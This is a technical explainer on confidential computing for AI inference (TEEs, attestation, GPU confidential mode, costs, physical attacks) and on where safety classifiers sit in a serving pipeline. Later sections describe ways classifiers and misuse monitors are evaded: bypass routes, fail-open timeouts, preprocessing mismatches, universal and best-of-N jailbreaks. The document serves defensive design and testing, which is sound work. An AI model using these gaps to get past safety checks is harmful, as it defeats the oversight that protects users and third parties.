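A dedicated engine keeps tenants apart, but the cloud firm that owns the server can still read the server's memory, where the screening company's weights and its tenants' posts are unencrypted while the model runs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is designed to prevent the cloud firm from reading this data.

Cloud trusted execution environments (TEEs) usually protect a whole virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that shares a physical server with others. A program called the hypervisor runs the virtual machines and can normally read their memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the protection to the GPU.

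Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) distinguishes three parties who may not trust one another: the model owner, the data owner and the hardware provider. In the screening service, these are the company, the forums and the cloud firm.

### From startup to shutdown

The cloud firm's hypervisor starts the confidential virtual machine and attaches a GPU. The company serving the model doesn't have to trust the hypervisor with its secrets, but it has to trust Intel or AMD to have built a processor that encrypts memory properly. The cloud firm can still switch the machine off or refuse to start it. If nobody checks that confidential mode is on, the cloud firm could start an ordinary virtual machine and read everything in it.

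Before the operating system starts, the processor's security hardware measures the software, which means computing a hash of it. Many systems measure one component after another and fold each hash into a running total. With *c* as a component, *H* as the hash function and *m* as the total so far:

$$m_i = H(m_{i-1} \,\|\, H(c_i))$$

A change to any component changes the final value, but the measurement covers only what loads at startup. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a confidential version of Kubernetes, the widely used system for managing servers, in which the virtual machine downloads the application after the hardware has finished measuring. The measured software therefore includes either a list of approved applications or a public key for verifying their signatures. Without either, a machine could pass attestation and then download an inference engine that copies out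 the weights.

The processor then signs a report containing the measurement. The GPU signs a second report with its own private key. According to NVIDIA, this key is fused into the chip at the factory and no software can read it. The company has to trust both manufacturers to keep their signing keys secret. If the company checks only the processor's report, the virtual machine might be sending the weights to a GPU with confidential mode switched off.

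A verifier compares these reports with reference values, which are the measurements it expects from approved software and firmware. The verifier can be the company's own program or an outside service. Asad and colleagues list five checks for the processor's report.

| Check | What skipping it permits |
|---|---|
| The signing key traces back to the manufacturer | A program with no special hardware signs its own report |
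| The signature is valid | Someone alters a genuine report |
| The measurement is on the approved list | A genuine TEE runs software that leaks the weights |
| The firmware is recent enough | An attacker uses a genuine processor with a known flaw |
| The report contains a random number the verifier has just sent | Someone reuses an old report from an honest machine |

The verifier also needs evidence that the approved measurement belongs to safe software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend publishing the source code and making the build reproducible, so that several parties can compile the same code and get identical files. A forum could then confirm that the measurement matches code that someone has inspected. Otherwise, the forum would know only that the company is running the program it said it would run, and that program might log every post.

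Once the reports pass, the confidential machine can receive the key to the weights. The company has encrypted the weights and keeps the key in a key management service, a program that hands out or uses keys only under set rules. The machine generates a temporary key pair and puts the public key in its attestation report. The service encrypts the weight key with that public key, so only this machine can read it. If the service skips the attestation check, a thief can request the key from any computer.

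Where the key service runs determines who else could get the key. The cloud firm's own key service is the most convenient, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an intruder who takes over the company's administrator account could edit the release rule and decrypt the weights. Running the key service on the company's own server removes that risk, but the company then has to write the code that checks attestation reports, and mistakes are easy to make. A third option is to run the key service inside the TEE so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels as requiring this. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when the engine needs to load the weights.

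To open an encrypted session, a forum's server checks the attestation report, takes the machine's public key from it and encrypts each post with that key, so only software inside the TEE can read the post. If the encryption ends at an ordinary gateway instead, whoever runs the gateway can read the posts. A forum that skips the attestation check has the same problem, because the gateway's operator could substitute their own key for the machine's. In Asad and colleagues' design, a forum can avoid checking every machine by relying on a signed list of approved ones, but it must then trust whoever signs the list.

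While the model runs, the company has to trust everything inside the virtual machine, including the operating system, the GPU driver and the inference engine. These and the hardware make up the trusted computing base, which is the set of components that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. A scheduling bug that mixes up two tenants' requests will still mix them up inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The company should also restrict where the machine can send data, because a debugging log that leaves the TEE in plain text exposes data that the encryption was meant to protect.

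At shutdown the processor discards its memory key, which makes any leftover encrypted memory unreadable, and the GPU has to clear its own memory before the next customer uses it. The company has to trust the firmware to do both. If the GPU doesn't clear its memory, the next customer might find the classifier's weights there. A forum can check beforehand that the attested code never saves its posts, but it can't inspect the server afterwards to confirm that they are gone.

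NVIDIA says that attestation typically happens once, at startup, so it doesn't slow down individual requests. However, a startup check would not detect an intruder who exploited the engine an hour later. A cloud product with "confidential" in its name doesn't guarantee strict settings either. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) describes tests on a machine with Secure Boot turned off. Secure Boot blocks unsigned startup software. Turning it off doesn't affect the paper's speed measurements, but a company that copied the setup for production would have a weaker system than it might expect.

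### Hopper and Blackwell

NVIDIA introduced confidential mode with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and extended it in Blackwell, which includes the B100, B200 and B300. In both generations, the processor and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange.

| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Link between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| NVLink, the fast link between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs |
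| GPU memory | Isolated from the host but probably not encrypted | Reportedly encrypted |

The missing NVLink encryption matters for models too large for one GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that H100s have to send data through the host processor to exchange it securely. It cites earlier measurements in which confidential machines exchanged data at about 3 GB per second, compared with 40 GB per second for ordinary ones. A screening classifier fits on one GPU, so the company could run it on Hopper without this slowdown, but its language model might need several GPUs.

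The sources disagree about whether NVIDIA's GPUs encrypt their memory. Chrapek and colleagues say that the H100 doesn't and that the B100 does, while Asad and colleagues say that the H100 does. In a 2026 post, NVIDIA says the B200 and B300 have NVLink encryption but doesn't mention memory encryption. Some of the disagreement may come from confusing isolation with encryption. A GPU can block the host from reading its memory while still storing the data unencrypted. That stops a dishonest administrator, but someone who could probe the memory itself might read the weights. Probing it would be hard because the memory sits in the same package as the GPU chip. An operator whose security claim depends on encrypted GPU memory should ask NVIDIA to confirm it for the exact GPU model.

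### What the protection costs

In benchmarks, turning on confidential mode reduced inference throughput by anywhere from almost nothing to more than a third. The table lists these losses as shares of normal throughput.

| Source | Hardware and model | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, Llama 2 7B | Various batch sizes and prompt lengths | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Mistral-7B | 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
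| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Qwen3-30B | 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen3-8B, standard software | 64 requests at once | 38.9% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen2.5-72B, improved software | 32 requests at once | 1.2% (median) |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 at once, replies of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 at once, replies of 256 tokens | 14.4% |
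| NVIDIA | B300s, Qwen3.5-397B | 4–256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |

Wang and colleagues report their losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference in speed by the slower speed. The table shows the difference as a percentage of the normal speed, as the other studies do.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains most of this variation. The GPU's arithmetic is barely slower in confidential mode. The delay comes from communication, and the amount of communication depends on the software and the load.

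Each time the processor gives the GPU a piece of work, the encrypted command takes about 12 microseconds longer than an ordinary one. If the software submits *n* pieces of work per step, each with an extra delay *c*, and a step normally takes time *T*, then:

$$\text{throughput lost} \approx \frac{nc}{T + nc}$$

In one test with vLLM, a step took 4.51 milliseconds and involved about 185 submissions. The formula predicts a 33% loss, and the measured speed fell by about that much, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Larger batches make each step longer but don't change the extra delay, so the loss would be 10% if a step took 20 milliseconds. Software can also record a series of GPU operations and replay them with one command, which makes *n* much smaller. In a synthetic test with 181 submissions per step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long without this technique and 1.04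 times as long with it.

A second delay arises when the GPU sends each new token back to the processor. With standard software, the GPU starts on the next token during this copy, but in confidential mode it has to wait for the copy to finish. This wait caused the 38.9% loss in the table. Moving the copying to a separate worker, along with related changes, removed nearly all of the loss.

When several GPUs share a model, they also have to encrypt the data they exchange over NVLink. This encryption cut the link's speed by 10–18%. The GPUs exchange the most data while processing the prompt, so encryption slows a short reply proportionally more than a long one. No software change can remove this slowdown completely, but using fewer GPUs reduces it. For MiniMax-M2.7, the slowdown was only 1.5% on four B200s, which still produced 94% as many tokens as eight.

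NVIDIA advertises performance of "up to 98%" of normal, but that figure describes favourable cases. The average loss across the fourteen settings in its table is 3.9%. NVIDIA says it also measured the time to the first token, but the table leaves that out. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the time to the first token worsened more than throughput, rising by 22% for Mistral-7B and 28% for Qwen3-30B.

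Asad and Grunseid's low figures support NVIDIA's, but both work for Confidential.ai, which builds a confidential-computing platform. Wang and colleagues work for Anonym, part of Mozilla, and Intel supported the study by Chrapek and colleagues. The two H100 studies used different clouds, processors and loads, and Wang and colleagues didn't trace the source of their delays, so the gap between the two studies' results is hard to explain fully.

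An average loss can also hide a sudden slowdown under load. With 32 requests at once, the typical wait for Qwen3-30B's first token was 2.9 seconds in normal mode and 20.8 seconds in confidential mode, because only the confidential server had reached its limit. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 15–25% spare capacity and then measuring where each model reaches its limit.

All four studies tested language models, so the screening company would have to measure its image classifier itself. For a small classifier that normally takes 2 milliseconds per batch and needs 100 submissions, the formula gives a loss of 37.5%. Larger batches or recorded operations would reduce the loss. The company could also skip the GPU and run the classifier in a processor's TEE. Chrapek and colleagues measured throughput losses of 5–11% for Llama 2 7B on a single Intel processor, and for small batches, using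 the processor cost less per token than renting a confidential H100.

### Attacks with physical access

A confidential virtual machine protects against the cloud firm's software but not necessarily against its technicians. Asad and colleagues explicitly distrust the cloud firm as operator of the hypervisor but trust it, as owner of the building, not to tamper with the hardware. The same company usually fills both roles, and three attacks disclosed between December 2024 and October 2025 show how much the protection depends on that trust.

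| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | What it exposed | Vendors' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Brief access to a memory module; for some modules, administrator access alone | About $10 | Encrypted memory of AMD SEV-SNP machines, which the attacker could overwrite with older contents | AMD released firmware that checks the memory at startup |
| Battering RAM (2025) | A small circuit board between the processor and a DDR4 memory module | About $50 | Data inside Intel's SGX, an older TEE for single programs; SEV-SNP memory again | Intel and AMD said their products don't cover physical attacks |
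| TEE.fail (2025) | A similar board on newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel's attestation keys; secret keys inside an SEV-SNP machine | Intel and AMD again said physical attacks were out of scope |

Memory modules carry a small chip that reports their size to the processor. BadRAM changes the reported size to twice the real one. Two addresses then lead to the same physical memory, and the attacker can use one to copy and replace encrypted data that belongs to the other. AMD's new startup check finds these duplicates. Battering RAM gets around the check by redirecting addresses only after startup.

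TEE.fail reads the traffic between the processor and its memory. These processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value. An observer can watch which encrypted values repeat while the processor signs something, work out the secret numbers involved, and use them to recover the signing key.

All three attacks can undermine attestation. With BadRAM and Battering RAM, an attacker can make an altered SEV-SNP machine report the measurement of the original. TEE.fail is worse for remote verifiers because it extracts Intel's attestation key from a machine, and anyone with that key can sign a false report about any software. TEE.fail also shows that a forged processor report can undermine NVIDIA's confidential mode, which relies on the processor's report to verify the machine that controls the GPU.

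A thief who can forge reports may not need to enter the cloud firm's data centre. Suppose the screening company's key service accepts a report from any genuine Intel processor, as long as the report contains the approved measurement. The thief could buy a server, extract its attestation key at home, use that key to sign a false report that the server is running the approved software, and request the key to the weights. All five checks in the earlier table would pass. A thief who also had the encrypted weight files could then decrypt them.

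The company can make this harder by accepting reports only from processors that the cloud firm has confirmed are in its data centres. The thief would then have to tamper with one of those machines. The company should also keep the encrypted weight files private, although encryption is meant to make that unnecessary, and have the key service record every request. A request from an unexpected location or at an unscheduled time might be the only sign of a forged report.

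These attacks need only cheap equipment, such as a $50 circuit board, but opening a server in a guarded building without being noticed is much harder. A TEE is still useful against a curious administrator or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor. It gives much weaker assurance against a state that can order the cloud firm to cooperate, or a small hosting company that nobody has inspected. RAND's top two security levels call for TEEs that withstand physical attacks, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. These processors do not meet that requirement.

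### Confidential services in use

*private ai clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta all have confidential inference systems in production. The designs differ in whose hardware they use and in how much outsiders can verify.

| Design | Status | Hardware | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | In use since 2024 | Servers with Apple's own chips | Published software images and a public log of approved versions |
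| Google Private AI Compute | In use since 2025 | Google's AI chips, with TEEs on AMD processors | Attestation by the user's device; an outside security review |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | Published in June 2025 | Any suitable TEE | Source code and reproducible builds |
| OpenAI Private Inference | Small trial since November 2026 | Not disclosed | Not yet clear |

Apple controls both ends of the connection, which makes verification easier. An iPhone encrypts a request only to servers whose software appears in the public log, so the user doesn't have to check anything. An outside company relays the request to hide the phone's network address. The servers have no remote login that would let Apple's staff look inside. Researchers can inspect the published software for code that saves requests, but they still have to trust what Apple says about its chips, because Apple designs the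 hardware that signs the attestation.

Google's design also encrypts data from the user's device to an attested environment in its data centres. The security firm NCC Group reviewed it and found a timing weakness in the relay that hides users' network addresses, which Google considered low-risk. An outside review can catch mistakes that a matching measurement would not reveal, but it covers only the version the reviewers saw.

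Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe principles for designers, so their paper is not evidence that Anthropic runs Claude this way. Its most demanding idea is to keep the weights of very dangerous models inside TEEs from the start of training, so that even the developer can't read them directly.

OpenAI's Sam Altman announced a trial of Private Inference on 25 November 2026. OpenAI says the service combines confidential computing with strict, verifiable controls to isolate customers' data while a model runs. A small group of customers is testing an alpha version, and OpenAI has published neither a price nor a date for a wider launch. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* that OpenAI has also not disclosed how the system works. Until it does, customers can't tell which software an attestation would cover or whether they could check it themselves.

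All these systems require users to trust someone. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* names the hardware manufacturers, the outside network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse. The provider still needs a way to check private prompts for misuse. In September 2026, OpenAI began rolling out an automated system that does this and returns only limited signals to the company, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026).

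### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the processor with readable data. It lets a server compute on encrypted data and return an encrypted answer that only the key holder can read. A forum could send an encrypted post and get back an encrypted verdict without revealing anything about the post, even to someone probing the server's memory.

The obstacle is speed. Chrapek and colleagues put the overhead at up to 10,000 times and cite work in which even simple image classifiers took minutes per image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic said in 2025 that the technique was not yet fast enough for AI inference. If an encrypted system produced two tokens a second on eight B200 GPUs, a 500-token reply would take over four minutes.

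Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7 in confidential mode on the same number of B200s and got 177 tokens a second for a single request and about 5,700 for 128 requests at once. Speed depends on the model, but an operator whose encrypted system ran at two tokens a second would probably need many times as much hardware to serve the same customers.

Homomorphic encryption also lacks some of the protections a TEE provides. It hides the forum's post from the server, but the server normally still holds the weights in readable form, so the cloud firm could copy them. The encryption also doesn't prove by itself that the server ran the right calculation. A dishonest operator could run a different classifier on the encrypted post, and the forum would need a separate proof to detect this. For now, encrypted computation may suit rare, very sensitive requests that can wait several minutes.

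### The same classifier makes the same mistakes

A TEE protects the machine that runs a classifier without changing what the classifier has learned. If *f* is the classifier and *f*<sub>TEE</sub> the same classifier inside a TEE, then apart from tiny numerical differences:

$$f_{\text{TEE}}(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

The model therefore misclassifies the same inputs inside the TEE as outside it. If a spammer has an altered image that the classifier permits on an ordinary server, the confidential server will decrypt the image, permit it as well, and return the verdict over a secure connection. Asad and colleagues state that their system does not prevent application bugs or attacks that copy a model through repeated queries. A backdoor in the weights also survives, because the TEE runs whatever model the company loads.

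A TEE can still affect which attacks are practical. In Djilani and colleagues' tests, attackers who held the weights succeeded far more often than attackers who saw only scores. A TEE stops the cloud firm's staff from copying the weights, which helps limit them to the less successful attacks. It doesn't hinder a spammer who could only query the model anyway, and it can't help if the company built its classifier on public weights that are a good substitute for the private ones.

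The screening company should therefore not raise its robustness figure after moving the classifier into a TEE, but it should repeat part of the test there. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode disables the timers that some software uses to choose the fastest GPU routines, so the software may choose different ones. These can round numbers differently, which could change the verdict on an image very close to the decision boundary. The company could check whether this happens often enough to matter by running a fixed set of ordinary and adversarial images on both systems and comparing the scores.

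## Placing safety classifiers in the serving path

The screening classifier makes the same mistakes inside a TEE as outside it, but the damage from each mistake depends on where the classifier runs in the service. An operator can check a request before the model answers it, check the answer as the model generates it, or search stored traffic later. A classifier in any of these positions can't stop a request that never reaches it, however accurate it is.

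### Before, during and after the answer

An input classifier reads the request before any answer goes out. If it takes time *c* and the language model takes time *m* to produce its first token, running one after the other delays the reply by both. The service can instead start them together and hold the first token until the verdict arrives:

$$T_{\text{in turn}} = c + m \qquad T_{\text{together}} = \max(c, m)$$

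If the classifier takes 80 milliseconds and the model takes 300, the user waits 380 milliseconds when they run in sequence and 300 when they start together. Starting them together wastes accelerator time on requests that the classifier then blocks, but the waste is small if such requests are rare. The drawback of an input classifier is that it can only predict from the prompt what the model will write.

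An output classifier can check the answer itself. Suppose it checks chunks of *k* tokens, the model takes time τ to generate each token, and each check takes time *c*. If the engine holds every chunk until it passes, the first text arrives *kτ + c* later than the model's first token. If the engine streams the text immediately, up to *k + c/τ* tokens can go out before the classifier stops the answer. At 50 tokens a second, with chunks of 25 tokens and checks of 100 milliseconds, the operator can either delay the first text by 0.6 seconds or risk sending about 30 tokens of a harmful answer. Even if the engine holds every chunk, some harmful content can get through, because a chunk may look harmless without the text that follows it.

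| Position | Added delay | Harm before a block | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | The classifier's time, or none if both start together | None | Immediately, whether the prompt passed |
| On the output stream | A pause, if the engine holds text back | Whatever text has gone out | Roughly how far the answer got |
| On stored traffic | None | All of it | Nothing until somebody acts, and then perhaps not which request was to blame |

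An answer that stops halfway gives an attacker more information than a plain refusal, because the stopping point shows roughly which passage crossed the classifier's threshold. The screening service can avoid this by holding each reply until all of it has been checked, and by returning the same refusal whichever classifier flagged it. Chatbot users would then have to wait for the full reply instead of reading it as it is generated.

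Classifying both inputs and outputs helps less than the classifiers' separate error rates suggest. If each classifier misses 10% of forbidden exchanges and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of those exchanges get past both. If half of the exchanges that one misses also get past the other, the figure is 5%. The rates of wrongful blocks nearly add together, so two classifiers that each block 0.1% of harmless requests may together block almost 0.2%. An assessor should test the pair on the same attacks instead of multiplying their published miss rates.

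### A route that skips the classifier

The screening company's gateway calls the classifier for every post that arrives at its main address. A developer might later add a batch endpoint for forums that upload archives overnight, or a retry path that sends failed requests straight to the inference engine. If nobody connects the new route to the classifier, the model receives unscreened posts.

Text can also enter the prompt after the classifier has checked it. Zhou and colleagues describe applications that add retrieved documents, memory and tool outputs to the prompt, and agents whose own output triggers further tool calls. If the company's code fetches a linked page after the classifier has approved the post, the classifier doesn't screen the page.

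A route that bypasses the safety classifiers is hard to detect from the overall block rate. If 1% of traffic takes that route, the rate hardly changes, but a spammer who finds the route can send every request through it unscreened.

To test whether any requests bypass the classifier, the company can create a marker, a harmless string or image that the classifier is set to always block. Engineers send the marker through every endpoint with every combination of options, and insert it wherever outside text enters the prompt. Any request that isn't refused reveals a gap. This test covers only the routes the engineers know about, so they should also compare logs to check that every request the engine ran has a matching classifier verdict.

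A better design makes the engine reject any request the classifier hasn't checked. The classifier signs a short permit containing a hash of the exact input, the request's number and an expiry time, and the engine verifies the permit before it runs anything. A developer who adds a new endpoint but forgets the classifier then gets an error the first time they test it.

### A timeout that lets requests through

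A gateway needs a limit on how long it waits for a classifier's verdict. If the limit is 200 milliseconds and the code allows a post when no verdict arrives in time, the service fails open. At a million posts a day, a timeout rate of 0.1% would let through about 1,000 unscreened posts daily. These would be disproportionately long texts and large images, because those usually take the most time to check.

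Failing closed (blocking any post without a verdict) turns a classifier outage into an outage for every forum. Anyone who can overload the classifier could then take down the whole service. The screening company could instead queue unchecked posts, since most can wait a few minutes. A live chat service might fall back on a smaller, faster classifier and switch off its riskier features until the main classifier recovers.

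Engineers can test whether the service fails closed by using a copy of it to stop the classifier, delay its replies past the limit, make it return malformed verdicts and fill its queue. The test marker should never get through. They should repeat the test at peak load with the largest inputs the service accepts. In production, the logs should record "no verdict" separately from "permitted", because a service that merges the two can fail open for months while its dashboard looks normal.

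### Different inputs for the classifier and the model

The classifier and the language model usually prepare their inputs with different code. If *p<sub>c</sub>* is the classifier's preprocessing and *p<sub>m</sub>* the model's, the service computes:

$$f(p_c(x)) \quad \text{and} \quad M(p_m(x))$$

Even a correct verdict from the classifier protects the model only if the classifier's preprocessed input contains everything important in the model's. If the classifier shrinks each image to 224 pixels a side while the model processes it at 1,000, small print that the model can read may be illegible to the classifier. A text classifier limited to 512 tokens misses most of a 5,000-token post. The classifier's and model's preprocessing programs can also handle transparent pixels, photo rotation settings and unusual characters differently.

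A robustness test that feeds prepared images directly to the classifier will miss these problems. Engineers need to send ordinary files of every accepted type through the whole service and compare the outputs of the two preprocessing steps. They can also place the marker at the beginning, middle and end of long texts, and at several sizes within images, then check that the classifier blocks it wherever the model can read it.

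The simplest fix is to decode each file once and give both programs the result. If the classifier has a length limit, the service can split a long post into overlapping pieces and check every piece, or reject the post.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of classifiers on a model's input and output stream. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, and use language models to generate training examples from it. One classifier reads the prompt. Another estimates, after each token of the answer, how likely the complete text is to be harmful, and stops the model if the estimate gets too high.

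Red teamers, people invited to attack the system, searched a prototype guarded by safety classifiers for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. They found none in more than 3,000 hours. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computation. An improved version refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic than the unguarded model and needed 23.7% more computation. On 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak attempts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

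The 3,000 hours and the low refusal rate therefore apply to different systems. When Anthropic opened a later version to the public for a week in February 2025, four participants passed all eight levels of the challenge, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak.

The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reads each answer together with its prompt, because some answers look harmless on their own. Doing this for all traffic would be costly, so a cheap classifier screens everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. If the cheap stage costs *c*₁, the expensive one *c*₂, and the first passes a share *q* to the second, the average cost is:

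$$c = c_1 + q\,c_2$$

In a hypothetical two-stage system, the first classifier checks every exchange using 0.5% as much computation as the model itself, and sends 1% of exchanges to a better classifier that uses 50%. Together, the classifiers use 1% as much computation as the model. The first classifier can be oversensitive because a harmless exchange that it flags goes to the better classifier instead of being refused. But the better classifier never sees an attack that the first one misses.

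Cunningham and colleagues report that their system refuses 0.05% of production traffic and uses one-fortieth of the computation needed to run their more compute-intensive classifier on everything. That saving is not relative to the 2025 system, so the new system's overhead can't be calculated by dividing the 2025 system's 23.7% by 40. Anthropic puts the new system's extra computation at about 1%. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, participants found one high-risk vulnerability, but no attack produced answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unguarded model's.

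Such tests mostly measure how accurately the classifiers label content. An operator who copied the design would still have to check its own service for routes that bypass the classifiers, timeouts that let traffic through unchecked, and differences between the input the classifiers check and the input the model receives.

### What private prompts hide from a monitor

A classifier can run inside the TEE next to the model, where it reads the decrypted prompt and returns a verdict without exposing the prompt to the operator's staff. This is enough to detect misuse when a single request contains all the evidence.

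Sometimes it doesn't. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. If each variation has an independent chance *p* of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one of *N* does is:

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If an attacker sends 500 variations of a harmful request, a classifier that stops 99.8% of such variations has a 63% chance of missing at least one. A monitor that compares the requests could detect the repetition long before the 500th. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes a less repetitive case, in which each request looks like ordinary research but the requests together look like a cyberattack.

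To find such patterns, a monitor needs earlier requests and some way of telling which ones belong together. Deleting the logs removes the earlier requests. Anonymous tokens remove the connection between them, and Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses a scheme of this kind, called a blind signature. The user's device picks a random token with hash *h*, multiplies it by a random disguise *r*, and asks the service to sign the result. With *e* and *n* as the service's public key and *d* as its private key:

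$$(h\,r^e)^d = h^d\, r \pmod n$$

The device divides by *r* and keeps *h<sup>d</sup>*, a valid signature on a token that the service has never seen. When the device later sends a request with the token, the service can confirm that it signed the token for some legitimate account but can't tell which one. It can still limit abuse by capping the number of tokens it issues to each account per day. But it can't tell whether 500 similar prompts came from one person or 500 people, the same gap that weakens stateful detection against Sybil accounts.

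There are compromises. Software inside the TEE could replace each account's name with a keyed hash that changes every week:

$$t = H(k, \text{account}, \text{week})$$

The monitor could then group an account's requests within a week without knowing whose they were, but it could not link them to the next week's requests, so it would miss an attack spread over months. The operator would also have to decide in advance when an alert may reveal the account, since otherwise nobody could suspend it.

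### How OpenAI and Anthropic check stored prompts

Many business customers had zero data retention, which means the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them. In June 2026 Anthropic ended this option for its most capable models and began keeping those models' traffic for 30 days. According to Anthropic, no employee can read these conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something, and each access goes into a log they can't alter.

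That did not satisfy banks and law firms. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that letting another company hold sensitive data meant notifying clients and rewriting contracts, and that rules often limit who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced in September and opened as a public beta on 23 November, lets these customers keep the stored traffic in their own cloud accounts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previews a similar system, Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI began rolling out in September.

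| | OpenAI: Private Safety Processing | Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| What the monitor checks | Patterns of misuse across related interactions | A rolling window of traffic, for signs of cyber or biological weapons work and of stolen credentials |
| Where the content stays | Storage the customer controls, or OpenAI's storage under the customer's keys | The customer's own cloud account, under the customer's keys |
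| What leaves | The alert's category and severity go to OpenAI; the full alert goes to the customer | Flags go to the customer |
| Who can review the content | The customer, who may share it with OpenAI | The customer |

Anthropic also receives an alert, but not access to the related data, according to Bloomberg's Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. The customer's alert, called a Safety Case, includes the type of harm and the numbers of the flagged transcripts, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*. The customer's security team then reads those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

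According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), the cloud provider runs the safeguards on Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, and the data stays within the provider's environment. Customers of these services have to trust the cloud provider's installation as well as Anthropic's software.

Both systems have exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, even under zero retention, because US law requires it to report such material. It may also withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice. One of the two replacements for zero retention keeps encrypted content on OpenAI's infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. The other, for investigating or preventing severe risks, allows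 staff to read what the classifiers flag. Anthropic offers customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review as separate options, so a forum's lawyer should ask which of them a supplier has turned on.

Customer-held keys also protect less than they seem to. The monitor has to decrypt the text to analyse it, so the promise that no employee can read the text depends on what the monitoring software does and who can change it. A TEE with attestation would let customers check the software, but neither company says in its announcement whether its monitor runs in one. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that confidential computing and attestation can support safety checks as well as privacy.

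Narrow alerts limit what a faulty or dishonest monitor could leak. If an alert can name one of 20 categories and one of five severity levels, there are 100 possible alerts, and each carries at most 6.6 bits:

$$\log_2(20 \times 5) \approx 6.6$$

Each alert carries so little information that someone would need many to smuggle out even a paragraph, and the customer could notice the volume. The lack of detail also makes mistakes hard for the provider to correct. If a hospital's legitimate virus research triggers a severe alert, OpenAI has to decide whether to restrict the account without seeing the research, unless the hospital chooses to share it.

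### Privacy and misuse

In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) compares conversations with AI to those with a doctor or lawyer, which the law protects because people need to speak frankly. He wants similar protection for AI, with exceptions for threats to life and dangers such as a massive cyberattack. The comparison supports strict limits on reading prompts, but it does not establish how confident a monitor should be before making an exception.

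A provider with good intentions can still be forced to disclose its users' chats. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* reports that a copyright case brought by the New York Times compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million chats from users who had no part in the dispute. An internal rule against reading chats offers no protection from such an order, but a provider can't hand over chats it never stored. Moving the logs to the customer's cloud reduces this risk for the provider but leaves a copy that a court could demand from the customer or an intruder could steal.

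The case for monitoring is that deleting records can also hurt the customers it protects. Anthropic says it has seen misuse involving stolen enterprise credentials, and a customer with no records might learn of such a theft only from the bill. Help Net Security cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Such attacks also harm people who never agreed to the risk created by someone else's privacy setting.

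Neither announcement gives the number of false alarms or the share of misuse that is detected by comparing requests but missed by checking them individually. Without those figures, outsiders can't judge how much storing prompts improves safety. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic gives reasons for keeping data for a meaningful period but not for choosing 30 days, and that it doesn't disclose the length of the window its monitor analyses. If a monitor needed 50 related requests within 30 days to raise an alert, it would miss someone who sent one a day.

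Anthropic also gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system was ready. It evidently considered the extra risk from those customers acceptable for a few months. That weakens the case for applying a strict rule to them, but it is little evidence about customers Anthropic knows less well.

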